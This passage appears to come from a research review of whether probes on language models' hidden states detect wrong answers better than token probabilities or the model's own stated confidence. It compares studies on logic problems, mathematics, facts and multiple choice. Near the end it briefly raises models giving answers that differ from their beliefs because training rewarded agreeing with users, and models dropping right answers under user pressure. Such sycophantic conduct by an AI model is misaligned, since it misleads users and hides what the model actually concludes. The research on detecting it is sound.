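| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
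| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it gives even the right answers a probability below 50%. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would reject all six answers.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model marked them right or wrong. The probe had a higher average K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best external score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14%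 for Llama.

Question difficulty can't explain the probe's advantage, because each comparison is between answers to the same question. A general tendency to reply "True" can't explain it either, since raising every answer's score by the same amount doesn't change their order. The remaining weakness in the comparison is that the probe was trained on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while the three external scores weren't trained on any. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and a classifier trained on P(True), the answer's probability and its wording would be harder to beat than any of the three.

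For 56% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 samples. The researchers added the right answer by hand, and for 9% of the questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The figure fell to 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. The probe was trained only on answers the model wrote, so it could not have learned what hand-added answers look like.

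However, recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing one, and the practical gain was small. The model's default answer was right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% only when the researchers added the missing right answers to the candidates. Gemma had the widest gap in K, but choosing its answers by probe score instead of probability raised its accuracy by only half a percentage point.

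### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced where a model loses information between its hidden states and its answer. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems, each with a list of premises and a possible conclusion. Half of the conclusions followed from the premises. In the other half, the conclusion no longer followed because of a single edit, usually adding or removing a negation. The model had to answer YES or NO, and it answered YES every time. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, on forms of argument that were not in the probe's training data.

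Compared with the written answers, which carry no information at all, this is an enormous gap. Compared with token probabilities it is a small one. Before a model chooses a token, it computes a raw score for each possible token, called a logit. In this task the choice depends on the margin between two of them:

margin = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

If the model can reply only YES or NO, it replies YES whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model answers YES to all four, but a cutoff of 3.5 would separate the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. Similarly, Qwen3-0.6B's margins were all positive, but they ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887.

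Changing only the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues fitted the cutoff on other forms of argument, but using the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%, mostly by shifting the margins to centre on zero.

The probe's advantage over the margin almost disappeared in larger models:

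| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50% | 93% | 85% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cutoff | 81% | 93% | 94% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's written answers were worse than the middle model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The largest model was failing to follow instructions, so a probe would look better than its written answers for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge.

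Part of the probe's score came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, because invalid conclusions made by adding a negation often sound odd. Other invalid conclusions were made by swapping the roles of two things in a sentence, so they use the same words as the valid ones. On these, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model was also checking the logic to some extent. Phi-3.5, a larger model that read the same problems, also carried the signal, and the same kind of probe scored even higher on its hidden states, at 0.990.

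Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other papers call hidden knowledge is already in the logits. Their results on logic problems support this better than their results on a second task, in which the 0.6-billion-parameter model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. The wrong positions were correct answers to other problems, so a position alone did not indicate whether it was correct. With four to six moves, neither the margin (0.54) nor the probe (0.58) was much better than guessing. With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The probe's lead on this task, which the model could only partly solve, was larger than on the logic problems.

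When the models wrote the conclusions themselves instead of judging them, the hidden states had no advantage over the text. Ten features of the text, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness for the 4-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text. In mathematics, the text features that Subhnil and colleagues used came close to their probe's performance.

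### Adding hidden states to a strong baseline

Li and colleagues measured how much a probe adds to a combined baseline, rather than comparing it with one output score at a time. The baseline used five groups of information: the answer itself, its length and format, the text, the prompt, and token probabilities together with agreement among samples. They trained one classifier on each group and another to combine the five scores. To test the hidden states, they added a sixth score from a probe and kept everything else the same.

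The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and both tasks came from cybersecurity. In one, the model read a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and had to recall its catalogue number. In the other, it answered multiple-choice questions. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors.

| Task and model | Outputs alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
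| Catalogue numbers, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Catalogue numbers, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

On catalogue numbers, a probe with an AUROC above 0.9 added almost nothing to what the outputs showed. However, this task is an odd test of knowledge because an answer counted as an error only if it contained a number that does not exist, so a real number for the wrong technique passed. The same numbers could also appear in both the training and the test answers, which lets a classifier memorise invented ones. For Qwen, the number alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983, which left little for the probe to add.

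The two tasks look more alike when the gain from hidden states is measured as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The hidden states closed 14% of that gap for both models on catalogue numbers, and 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice. Llama's 24% is partly an artefact, because Llama tended to explain its choice and the main baseline included only the text of the chosen option. When the baseline included the full response, the hidden states' added value for Llama fell from 0.060 to 0.039, or 17% of the gap. The hidden states therefore made a similar, modest contribution in all four cases.

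Even this may overstate what the hidden states add. The text classifiers in the baseline counted words and short strings of characters, so they captured far less of the questions' meaning than a language model does. Another model's hidden states might have provided part of the same gain, as they did in Ashuach and colleagues' experiments. The multiple-choice baseline also left out the model's own assessment of its answer, which was the best external score in every setting that Gekhman and colleagues tried. A weaker baseline makes a probe look more useful. When Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities and the agreement among samples from the baseline, the probe's added value grew, but the combined predictions got worse.

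Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much probes overlap with token probabilities. The probes predicted how badly a model would guess the next word of a text, which is related to correctness but not the same. Across 14 models, controlling for the model's confidence in its top guess and for the overall size of the hidden state removed an average of 60% of the correlation between the probes' predictions and the model's actual error. The remaining correlation varied widely between models. It was clear in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters but very small in those with 3 and 8 billion.

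In the Pythia family, whose training data and method are public, models with one combination of layers and attention heads developed the signal early in training and then lost it, although their predictions kept improving. If answer correctness behaves the same way, hidden knowledge may depend on how a particular model happened to be built and trained. The evidence on model families is inconsistent. Llama had the smallest gap in Gekhman and colleagues' study, but a larger added value than Qwen in Li and colleagues' study.

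### Large gaps over a weak baseline

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger gaps. The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from the right and wrong options of 50 multiple-choice questions, then answered new questions from the same set by choosing the option furthest along it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, this method was right 45–80% of the time across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Choosing the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability gave the right answer 35–48% of the time. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the direction was right 72–81% of the time and the text probabilities 29–40%.

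That baseline is weak. The model scores each option as a continuation of the question, without the other options in the prompt, so a right answer with unusual wording can get a low score. A stronger baseline would list all the options with letters and have the model pick one. The direction also had the advantage of being fitted on 50 labelled questions, while the baseline used none. This labelled data mattered a great deal on TruthfulQA. For the three smallest models, a direction fitted on TruthfulQA itself beat the baseline by 38 to 45 percentage points, but one fitted on science questions beat it by only 5 to 13.

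The method also failed on answers that a model wrote freely. The researchers used the science direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to each TriviaQA question, and 35.3% of the choices were correct, compared with 36.0% of the model's default answers. Perfect choices would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to the change of format, since the direction came from short, tidy options and the model wrote full sentences.

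They also found that directions fitted on different tasks were nearly at right angles, and they infer that models represent several separate kinds of correctness. The angles are weak evidence for this, because a direction estimated from 50 questions is noisy, and in a space of thousands of dimensions two noisy estimates of the same direction can look unrelated. In the smaller Qwen model, for example, the science direction was almost at right angles to the biology direction, yet it improved the model's score on biology questions by 20 percentage points.

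### When to expect a gap

Hidden states should predict correctness better than the written answer whenever information is lost between the two. Response bias is the clearest example. Villuri and colleagues varied the prompt wording, the labels for the two replies and their order across five models. In 90 combinations with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the margins shifted further to one side (rank correlation −0.93). The smallest Qwen model already had the bias before it was trained to please users, so that training did not cause it.

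A tendency to avoid saying "I don't know" could have a similar effect. The LessWrong forum post *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* discusses why a model might answer a question even though its hidden states mark the question as unanswerable. The post suggests that models see few examples of people admitting ignorance, and that training on human feedback favours any answer over none. It also notes that the apparent marker may track something else, such as plausibility.

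Poor calibration also produces gaps between hidden states and written replies in numerical estimates. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written replies, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model. But a few dozen known values are also enough to correct written estimates that are consistently too low. Comparing the linear model with uncorrected replies therefore doesn't separate hidden knowledge from miscalibration.

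A small model may also compute something useful in its middle layers but have too few layers left to use it. The short ant problems fit this description. More reasoning can then make up part of the difference. The 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 50% to 90% accuracy on the logic problems when it was given up to 2,048 tokens to reason. The probe had reached 90% from the model's hidden states without any reasoning. Sometimes the hidden states simply encode the answer before the model writes it. In *Reasoning Theater*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, a probe predicted the right answer to a history question with high confidence before the prompt had ended, while the model went on to write that it needed to recall the answer.

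When a model has learned something false, its hidden states should reveal no more than its outputs do. Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Chi and colleagues in which the hidden states behind such errors were indistinguishable from those behind correct answers. This would explain why Orgad and colleagues' probes had trouble with errors that a model makes consistently. Kazei argues more generally that nothing forces a model to represent correctness, because correctness is a relation between an answer and the world. By contrast, the model itself decides whether to refuse a question, so its hidden states must contain that decision somewhere.

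### Evidence from larger models

Nearly all of these findings come from small models. Orgad, Gekhman, Li and their colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while Villuri and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion. The effect of size within that range is unclear. On the logic problems, the probe's lead over the margin shrank in larger models. In the study by Armstrong and colleagues, the direction's lead on science questions grew from 20 percentage points for the smaller Qwen model to 32 for the larger one, but this was only a lead over the weak baseline.

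*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested probes that read a model's hidden state before the answer and distinguish facts the model knows from facts it got wrong in all eight attempts. The probes performed worse on larger models, with an AUROC of 0.953 at 8 billion parameters, 0.923 at 12 billion and 0.890 at 31 billion. Three models from two families don't establish a trend, and the facts that a larger model still gets wrong may be harder to tell apart from those it knows.

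Good evidence about unexpressed knowledge in frontier models comes from tests that don't examine hidden states. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the strongest models, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the original passage up to the fact and asking it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse. A model might know that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which famous band first played there.

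GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this test, yet without reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. When the models could choose from a list, they did as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, which resembles Gekhman and colleagues' finding that a model can recognise an answer it never produces.

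Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may often bring out knowledge that seems to be available only in hidden states. Their definitions do widen the gap between storing a fact and knowing it, because a model had to succeed on only one of two tasks to count as having stored a fact but on all four questions to count as knowing it. Even so, their result means that to show a frontier model's hidden states hold more than its outputs, a probe would have to predict correctness better than outputs the model produces after reasoning and under several phrasings of the question. The studies of small models mostly used a single prompt and no reasoning.

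## Telling correctness from the model's own confidence

Comparing answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the explanation for a probe's success, but not confidence. If a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a probe can rank them well by detecting only that confidence.

Suppose a model gives 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones, then judges whether each is correct. It accepts 700 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones. A probe that detects only this verdict has an AUROC of 0.77 for correctness. But in the conflict cases, where the verdict is wrong, the probe scores all 100 wrong answers that the model accepts above all 50 right answers that it rejects.

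### Four kinds of answer

Lu sorted answers by whether they were right and by self-judgement, the model's own verdict when a separate prompt asks whether its answer is correct. For the question "What is 14 × 14?", the four cells look like this:

| | Model endorses its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A: 196, endorsed | B: 196, rejected |
| Wrong answer | C: 197, endorsed | D: 197, rejected |

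A probe that detects correctness should score correct solutions that the model judges wrong above wrong solutions that it judges correct, and a probe that detects the model's self-judgement should rank them the other way round. Solutions that the model judges accurately can't distinguish the two kinds of probe, because both score the correct ones above the wrong ones.

Yet A and D are where most of the training data come from when a model judges its answers well. A difference-of-means probe then points roughly along

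W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

where μ_A is the average hidden state of the answers in cell A, and likewise for the other cells. Lu splits this contrast into two directions:

W_judgement = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

W_correctness = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

W_judgement compares endorsed answers with rejected ones of the same correctness. W_correctness compares right answers with wrong ones that got the same verdict. When the two are added, μ_B and μ_C cancel:

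W_judgement + W_correctness = μ_A − μ_D = W_mix

So the usual contrast always mixes the two signals. Subtracting them instead gives W_judgement − W_correctness = μ_C − μ_B, and multiplying the sum by the difference shows how the mixture treats the conflict cases:

W_mix · (μ_C − μ_B) = |W_judgement|² − |W_correctness|²

The left side is the average score of C minus the average score of B. If the model's verdict changes the hidden state more than correctness does, the probe on average gives higher scores to wrong answers that the model endorses than to right answers that the model rejects.

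For example, suppose each hidden state is two numbers. The first is 2 if the model endorses the answer and −2 if it rejects it. The second is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. W_mix is then (4, 2). It gives endorsed right answers (A) a score of 10 and rejected wrong answers (D) a score of −10, so it would appear to detect correctness perfectly if tested only on those two groups. But it gives endorsed wrong answers (C) a score of 6 and rejected right answers (B) a score of −6.

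### Which signal carries over to new questions

Lu tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers and on questions about which actor played a given film character. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave "Yes" a probability of at most 0.3 or at least 0.7 for both answers. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of the answer, before the request for a verdict.

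The directions fitted on one subject were then used to rank the conflict cases from the other. The table gives the AUROC of W_judgement for predicting the verdict and of W_correctness for predicting correctness, averaged over the middle and later layers.

| Model | Mathematics to films: judgement | Mathematics to films: correctness | Films to mathematics: judgement | Films to mathematics: correctness |
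|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The self-judgement direction transferred every time. The correctness direction did worse than chance every time, usually ranking wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected. An ordinary difference-of-means direction, which Lu fitted without using any verdicts, also favored the wrong, endorsed answers, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87 for ranking them above the right, rejected ones.

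The gap between the two directions kept its sign in all eight tests when Lu matched the conflict cases on length, removed the effect of the answer's average token probability, or derived the directions only from differences between answers to the same question. Random directions and directions fitted on shuffled labels produced no comparable gap.

Lu also applied the directions unchanged to TruthfulQA and to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Lu inserted each option's letter as if the model had chosen it, then asked the model to judge the answer. Across 16 tests, the self-judgement direction scored 0.54 to 0.82 and the correctness direction 0.21 to 0.49. One gap disappeared after Lu controlled for the option letter and its probability, and some tests had few cases of one kind. For Llama on MMLU, only 13 of the conflict cases were right answers that the model had rejected.

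### How far the result reaches

An AUROC below 0.5 for a direction built to detect correctness sounds paradoxical, but the algebra allows it. By the same steps as before,

W_correctness · (μ_B − μ_C) = |W_correctness|² − W_correctness · W_judgement

This is negative when the two directions overlap enough. The overlap was there before any transfer, since the correctness direction failed on new conflict cases in seven of eight tests within a single subject. A likely reason is that a yes-or-no verdict measures confidence only coarsely. Among the answers a model endorses, the right ones may still get a firmer "Yes", and some of that difference in confidence then ends up in W_correctness.

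The hidden states did contain some information about correctness. When Lu used all four cells and compared answers to the same question, the transferred correctness direction scored right answers higher than wrong ones in every test, after allowing for the verdict. But the verdict influenced the score two to four times as much as correctness did. On mathematics questions, Llama's correctness direction passed the conflict test when it was fitted on other mathematics questions, with an AUROC of 0.69.

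Most published correctness probes are also built differently from Lu's, which use differences of means and so pick up every feature that differs between the groups. Logistic regression can cancel an unwanted feature, so a logistic regression probe trained on enough conflict cases could learn to discount the verdict. Lu did not test trained classifiers of this kind or models above 14 billion parameters.

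The study also kept only questions that a model answered both rightly and wrongly, which lie at the edge of its ability, and the filter for firm verdicts then removed many of these. For Qwen2.5-7B, 2,307 of 5,549 mathematics questions and 912 of 17,856 film questions remained. The models often misjudged their answers to these questions. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, while Qwen2.5-14B endorsed 45% and 11%. The smaller model mostly answered "Yes" and the larger mostly "No", much like the response bias that Villuri and colleagues found in logic problems. The study therefore shows which signal prevails when correctness and self-judgement conflict, but not how often they conflict in ordinary use.

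### Right and wrong at equal confidence

Another approach is to hold confidence fixed and see whether anything inside the model still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Patel, Chen and colleagues did this with MMLU questions in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026). They measured uncertainty by how evenly a model spread probability over the four options, kept the most and least certain quarters of the questions, and compared the features that sparse autoencoders extracted from the hidden states.

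In Llama-3.1-8B, 255 features were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones and had no detectable link to uncertainty. Another 700 features were linked only to uncertainty, and 102 were linked to both uncertainty and incorrectness. Gemma-2-9B had more features of each kind. The hidden states therefore differ between right and wrong answers even when the model is about equally confident in them.

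The distinction is weak, though. The strongest uncertainty features differed by more than six standard deviations between the two groups being compared, while no incorrectness feature reached 0.8. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the middle instead of comparing the extremes, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that category, and most of the others were also linked to uncertainty. The three features in their best-known result, which predict correctness with an AUROC of about 0.79, were linked to both uncertainty and incorrectness. The right and wrong answers also came from different questions, so a feature that marks a tricky subject could be mistaken for one that marks an error.

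How useful a correctness probe is depends on how often the model is confidently wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared probes with the models' own confidence on the half of each dataset where the models were most confident. The probes helped where confident verdicts were often wrong, but added little on datasets where 74–83% of those verdicts were right.

### What a stated verdict measures

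So far "confidence" has meant both a model's verdict and the probabilities it gives to its answers, but these behave differently. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, the models were given their answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". They had not been told about this choice when they gave the rating.

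In four models without long reasoning, confidence stated on a scale of verbal labels predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, while the calibrated probabilities of the answer options reached 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence predicted the model's later decision to show or withhold the answer better than it predicted correctness, typically by 0.13. The option probabilities predicted both about equally well. Kumaran concludes that a stated rating mainly reflects the model's readiness to stand behind an answer.

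The self-judgement in Lu's study may partly reflect a readiness to commit, as Lu acknowledges. If so, the signal that carried over from mathematics to films was only loosely an assessment of the evidence. Kumaran also looked inside two Gemma models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, larger than any that Lu tested. The hidden state after the answer predicted the later decision, and the part linked to the decision was nearly at right angles to the part linked to correctness. In these models, at least, a probe might be able to isolate a component of correctness from commitment.

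A probe can also detect errors that the model's stated confidence does not reflect. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a linear probe achieved an AUROC above 0.98 at detecting errors that researchers had inserted into a model's reasoning, while the model's stated confidence was nearly useless for this. But the probe's score did not predict whether an error would reach the final answer. Inserted errors may also stand out as text the model would not have written, making them easier to detect than the model's own mistakes.

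### Answer mass

A different explanation replaces the verdict with the answers a model tends to give. In mathematics, many different solutions end in the same number. The answer mass m(a) is the total probability that the model gives to all texts that end in answer a. How far the model settles on one answer is the concentration of these masses:

C₂ = Σ m(a)²

If three answers have masses of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the concentration is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. This is also the chance that two independent attempts give the same answer.

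*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) proposes that directions that seem to represent correctness actually represent concentration and mass. An "answer basin" is the set of all texts that lead to one answer. According to the hypothesis, a direction in the hidden state at the end of the question orders questions by concentration, and a direction in the hidden state at the end of an answer orders the possible answers by mass. A correctness probe would then succeed because the right answer usually has the most mass, and it should fail when a wrong answer has more.

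The first half of this proposal would explain why probes that read only the question succeed. In four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, a linear probe correctly ranked pairs of new questions by concentration 63–78% of the time. The questions covered school mathematics, social bias and safety.

Yu and colleagues also trained probes only on wrong answers. They measured each option's mass as the probability the model gave its letter, averaged over different orders of the options. For each of 100 questions, they took the wrong answers with the most and the least mass and trained the probe to score the one with more mass higher. The probe then chose among all four options on new science questions from ARC-Challenge. The table shows how often it chose correctly.

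| Model | Option with the most probable text | Probe trained on pairs with large mass gaps | Probe trained only on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56% | 73% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65% | 87% | 83% |

A probe can evidently pick right answers without ever having seen one, so accuracy should not be taken as proof that a probe represents correctness. The result doesn't prove that the hidden states represent mass either, because wrong answers with more mass are probably also more plausible, and a direction for plausibility would give the same result. The first column is again the weak baseline that Armstrong and colleagues used. Choosing the option with the most mass would be a stronger baseline and would show whether the probe adds anything beyond mass.

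### When mass and correctness conflict

Yu and colleagues also trained ordinary correctness probes on two selections of answer pairs, both labeled correctly. In the aligned pairs, the right answer had much more probability mass than the wrong one, and in the conflicting pairs it had much less. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, the probes trained on aligned pairs beat the text-probability baseline for all four models, and those trained on conflicting pairs fell below it. The probes trained on conflicting pairs had apparently learned to give higher scores to answers with little mass, which are usually wrong on new questions.

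The effect was much weaker when a model reasoned freely. For GSM8K, the researchers sampled 128 solutions per question from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A probe trained on aligned pairs selected a correct solution for 148 of 188 new questions (79%), and one trained on conflicting pairs did so for 133 (71%). In the conflicting training pairs, the wrong answer appeared in 102 of the 128 solutions on average and the right one in 26, so a probe that had only learned to prefer rare answers should have done far worse than 71%. In another GSM8K comparison, both kinds of probe beat the baseline for Gemma-3-4B. Mass seems to account for less of the signal here, perhaps because a written solution contains other signs of whether the work is sound.

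Steering produced a similar conflict. The researchers added a difference-of-means direction, pointing from wrong answers to right ones, to the hidden states of Gemma-3-4B. This raised the probability of the right answer more than that of the wrong one on questions where the right answer already had more mass, but did the reverse where the wrong answer had more. However, they computed the direction only from questions where the right answer had more mass, so, like Lu's W_mix, it combined correctness with mass from the start. The experiment used one small model and two sets of questions.

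Gekhman and colleagues' probe sometimes ranked first a correct answer that the model had never produced in 1,000 attempts, which answer mass alone can hardly explain. Answer mass may be the easiest signal for a probe to learn, particularly from a hundred multiple-choice questions, but it may not be the only one available.

It is also unclear how mass relates to self-judgement. A model probably endorses the answers it gives most often, so both explanations predict similar results. Lu controlled for the average token probability of one written answer, but many differently worded solutions contribute to the mass of the same answer. To separate the explanations, researchers would need answers sorted by mass, the model's verdict and correctness at once.

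### Errors built on real associations

Confident errors are the conflict cases that matter most in practice. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided a model's factual errors by their source. A model asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may write "Chicago", which is false but often appears with Obama's name in the training data. The researchers call this an associated hallucination. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete the same sentence about her with "Portland". They call this an unassociated hallucination, because nothing the model has learned about her supports the answer.

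Cheang and colleagues used questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. To tell the two kinds of error apart, they stopped later tokens from drawing on the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of 12,293 answers by Llama-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

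The researchers then tried to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

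Mistral-7B gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.92 for the hidden state at the last token. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed did no better on the associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62 for both models. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and that recall looks much the same whether or not it produces a correct answer.

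This fits evidence from Ashuach and colleagues that much of the signal on factual questions comes from the model's familiarity with the subject. An ordinary test set does not control the mix of associated and unassociated errors, so a high AUROC may come mostly from obscure subjects, where the model's guessing is easy to detect. Wikipedia page views alone identified unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87. Associated errors are concentrated among well-known people, whom users are more likely to ask about.

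On associated errors, the probability of the answer carried no information, so the probe must have detected something else to reach 0.69. It could have detected a weak sign of falsehood, or just the kind of question. The test pooled questions about parents, spouses and birth dates, and a model may make associated errors more often on some of these than on others.

The difference between the two kinds of error limits refusal training as well as detection. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of new questions with associated errors, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it would have answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions with such errors.

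### A probe that follows the answer a model keeps

Another way to separate correctness from confidence is to change a conversation and see which one a fixed probe tracks. *Not One Belief* trained probes on models' first answers to factual questions, then kept them fixed while a simulated user replied. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 200 TriviaQA questions.

When the user only asked the model to answer again, 81 wrong answers stayed wrong. The probe's scores for them still rose by 0.38 on average, and by 0.32 when the probe had not seen the same questions in training, although a probe for correctness should have left them roughly unchanged. Scores also rose by 0.64 when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the user talked the model out of a right answer. The paper describes the probe as following the answer the model keeps and explicitly makes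 no claim about what the model believes.

Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of the 81 errors, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording. The model still showed some sensitivity to its mistakes. When the user allowed it to abstain, it did so on 94% of the persistent errors and on 62% of the answers that had stayed right.

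After a user argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for correctness fell from 0.848 to 0.649, while the AUROC of P(True) barely changed, from 0.852 to 0.862. In this setting, asking the model about its answer worked better than reading its hidden states with a probe from an earlier turn.

The interpretation remains uncertain because wrong answers start with low scores and right ones with high scores. If a second turn disturbs the hidden states in a way that pushes every score towards the middle, the scores of persistent errors will rise even if those states don't represent persistence. On questions left out of the probe's training, the pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B and, less strongly, for Llama-3-8B, but not for Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B or Phi-4. The study found the pattern after its results failed to support the hypotheses fixed in advance, so the pattern needs a new test. Even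 so, the fall in AUROC means that a probe trained on first answers may stop working once a user replies.

### Belief as the thing to measure

A defender of probes can accept most of this evidence and reply that the purpose of truth elicitation is to find out what the model believes. If everything a model has learned points to 197, nothing in its hidden states can reveal that the answer is 196. A probe can show at most that the model believes the answer is 197. Lu's conflict cases are, by construction, those where the model's verdict is wrong, so a probe that read the model's sincere verdict perfectly would get every one of them wrong, even though it had correctly identified what the model believes.

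The reply assumes that the probe reads belief, but the signals in these studies measure belief imperfectly. A model that rejects more than half of its right answers to mathematics problems may be biased towards "No" without believing those answers are wrong. Readiness to show an answer to a user can reflect habits from training. Answer mass measures what a model is likely to write, which may include common mistakes that it would identify as wrong if asked.

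A probe that only repeats the verdict a model would give on request is also of little use. For truth elicitation, a probe would be useful when the model's answer differs from what it believes, for instance because training rewarded it for agreeing with users. Testing the defender's reply would require cases of this kind, but the conflict cases in these studies are ones where the model's verdict or usual answer conflicts with the facts.

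## Whether answer correctness and statement truth are the same feature

If a model has a single internal signal for what it treats as true, the signal should appear both when the model reads "14 × 14 = 196" and when it writes 196 as its own answer. A probe trained on one kind of text should then work on the other. This would make training data easier to collect, because researchers could write thousands of true and false statements about settled facts instead of generating and grading the model's own answers.

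Truth and correctness do not always coincide. "Sydney is the largest city in Australia" is true, but it is a wrong answer to a question about the capital. A program can be a correct answer but is neither true nor false, although the statement that it passes its tests is true or false.

A model's hidden states depend only on the tokens so far, so the same text in the same context produces the same hidden states whether the model or a researcher wrote it. However, the model-written answers and researcher-written statements that researchers collect differ in content and in the text around them. A model's own wrong answers were probable under the model, while the false statements in research datasets often come from swapping in another city or number. Because of such differences, a probe trained on one kind of text can fail on the other even if the model represents truth in only one way.

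### Four tests and their weaknesses

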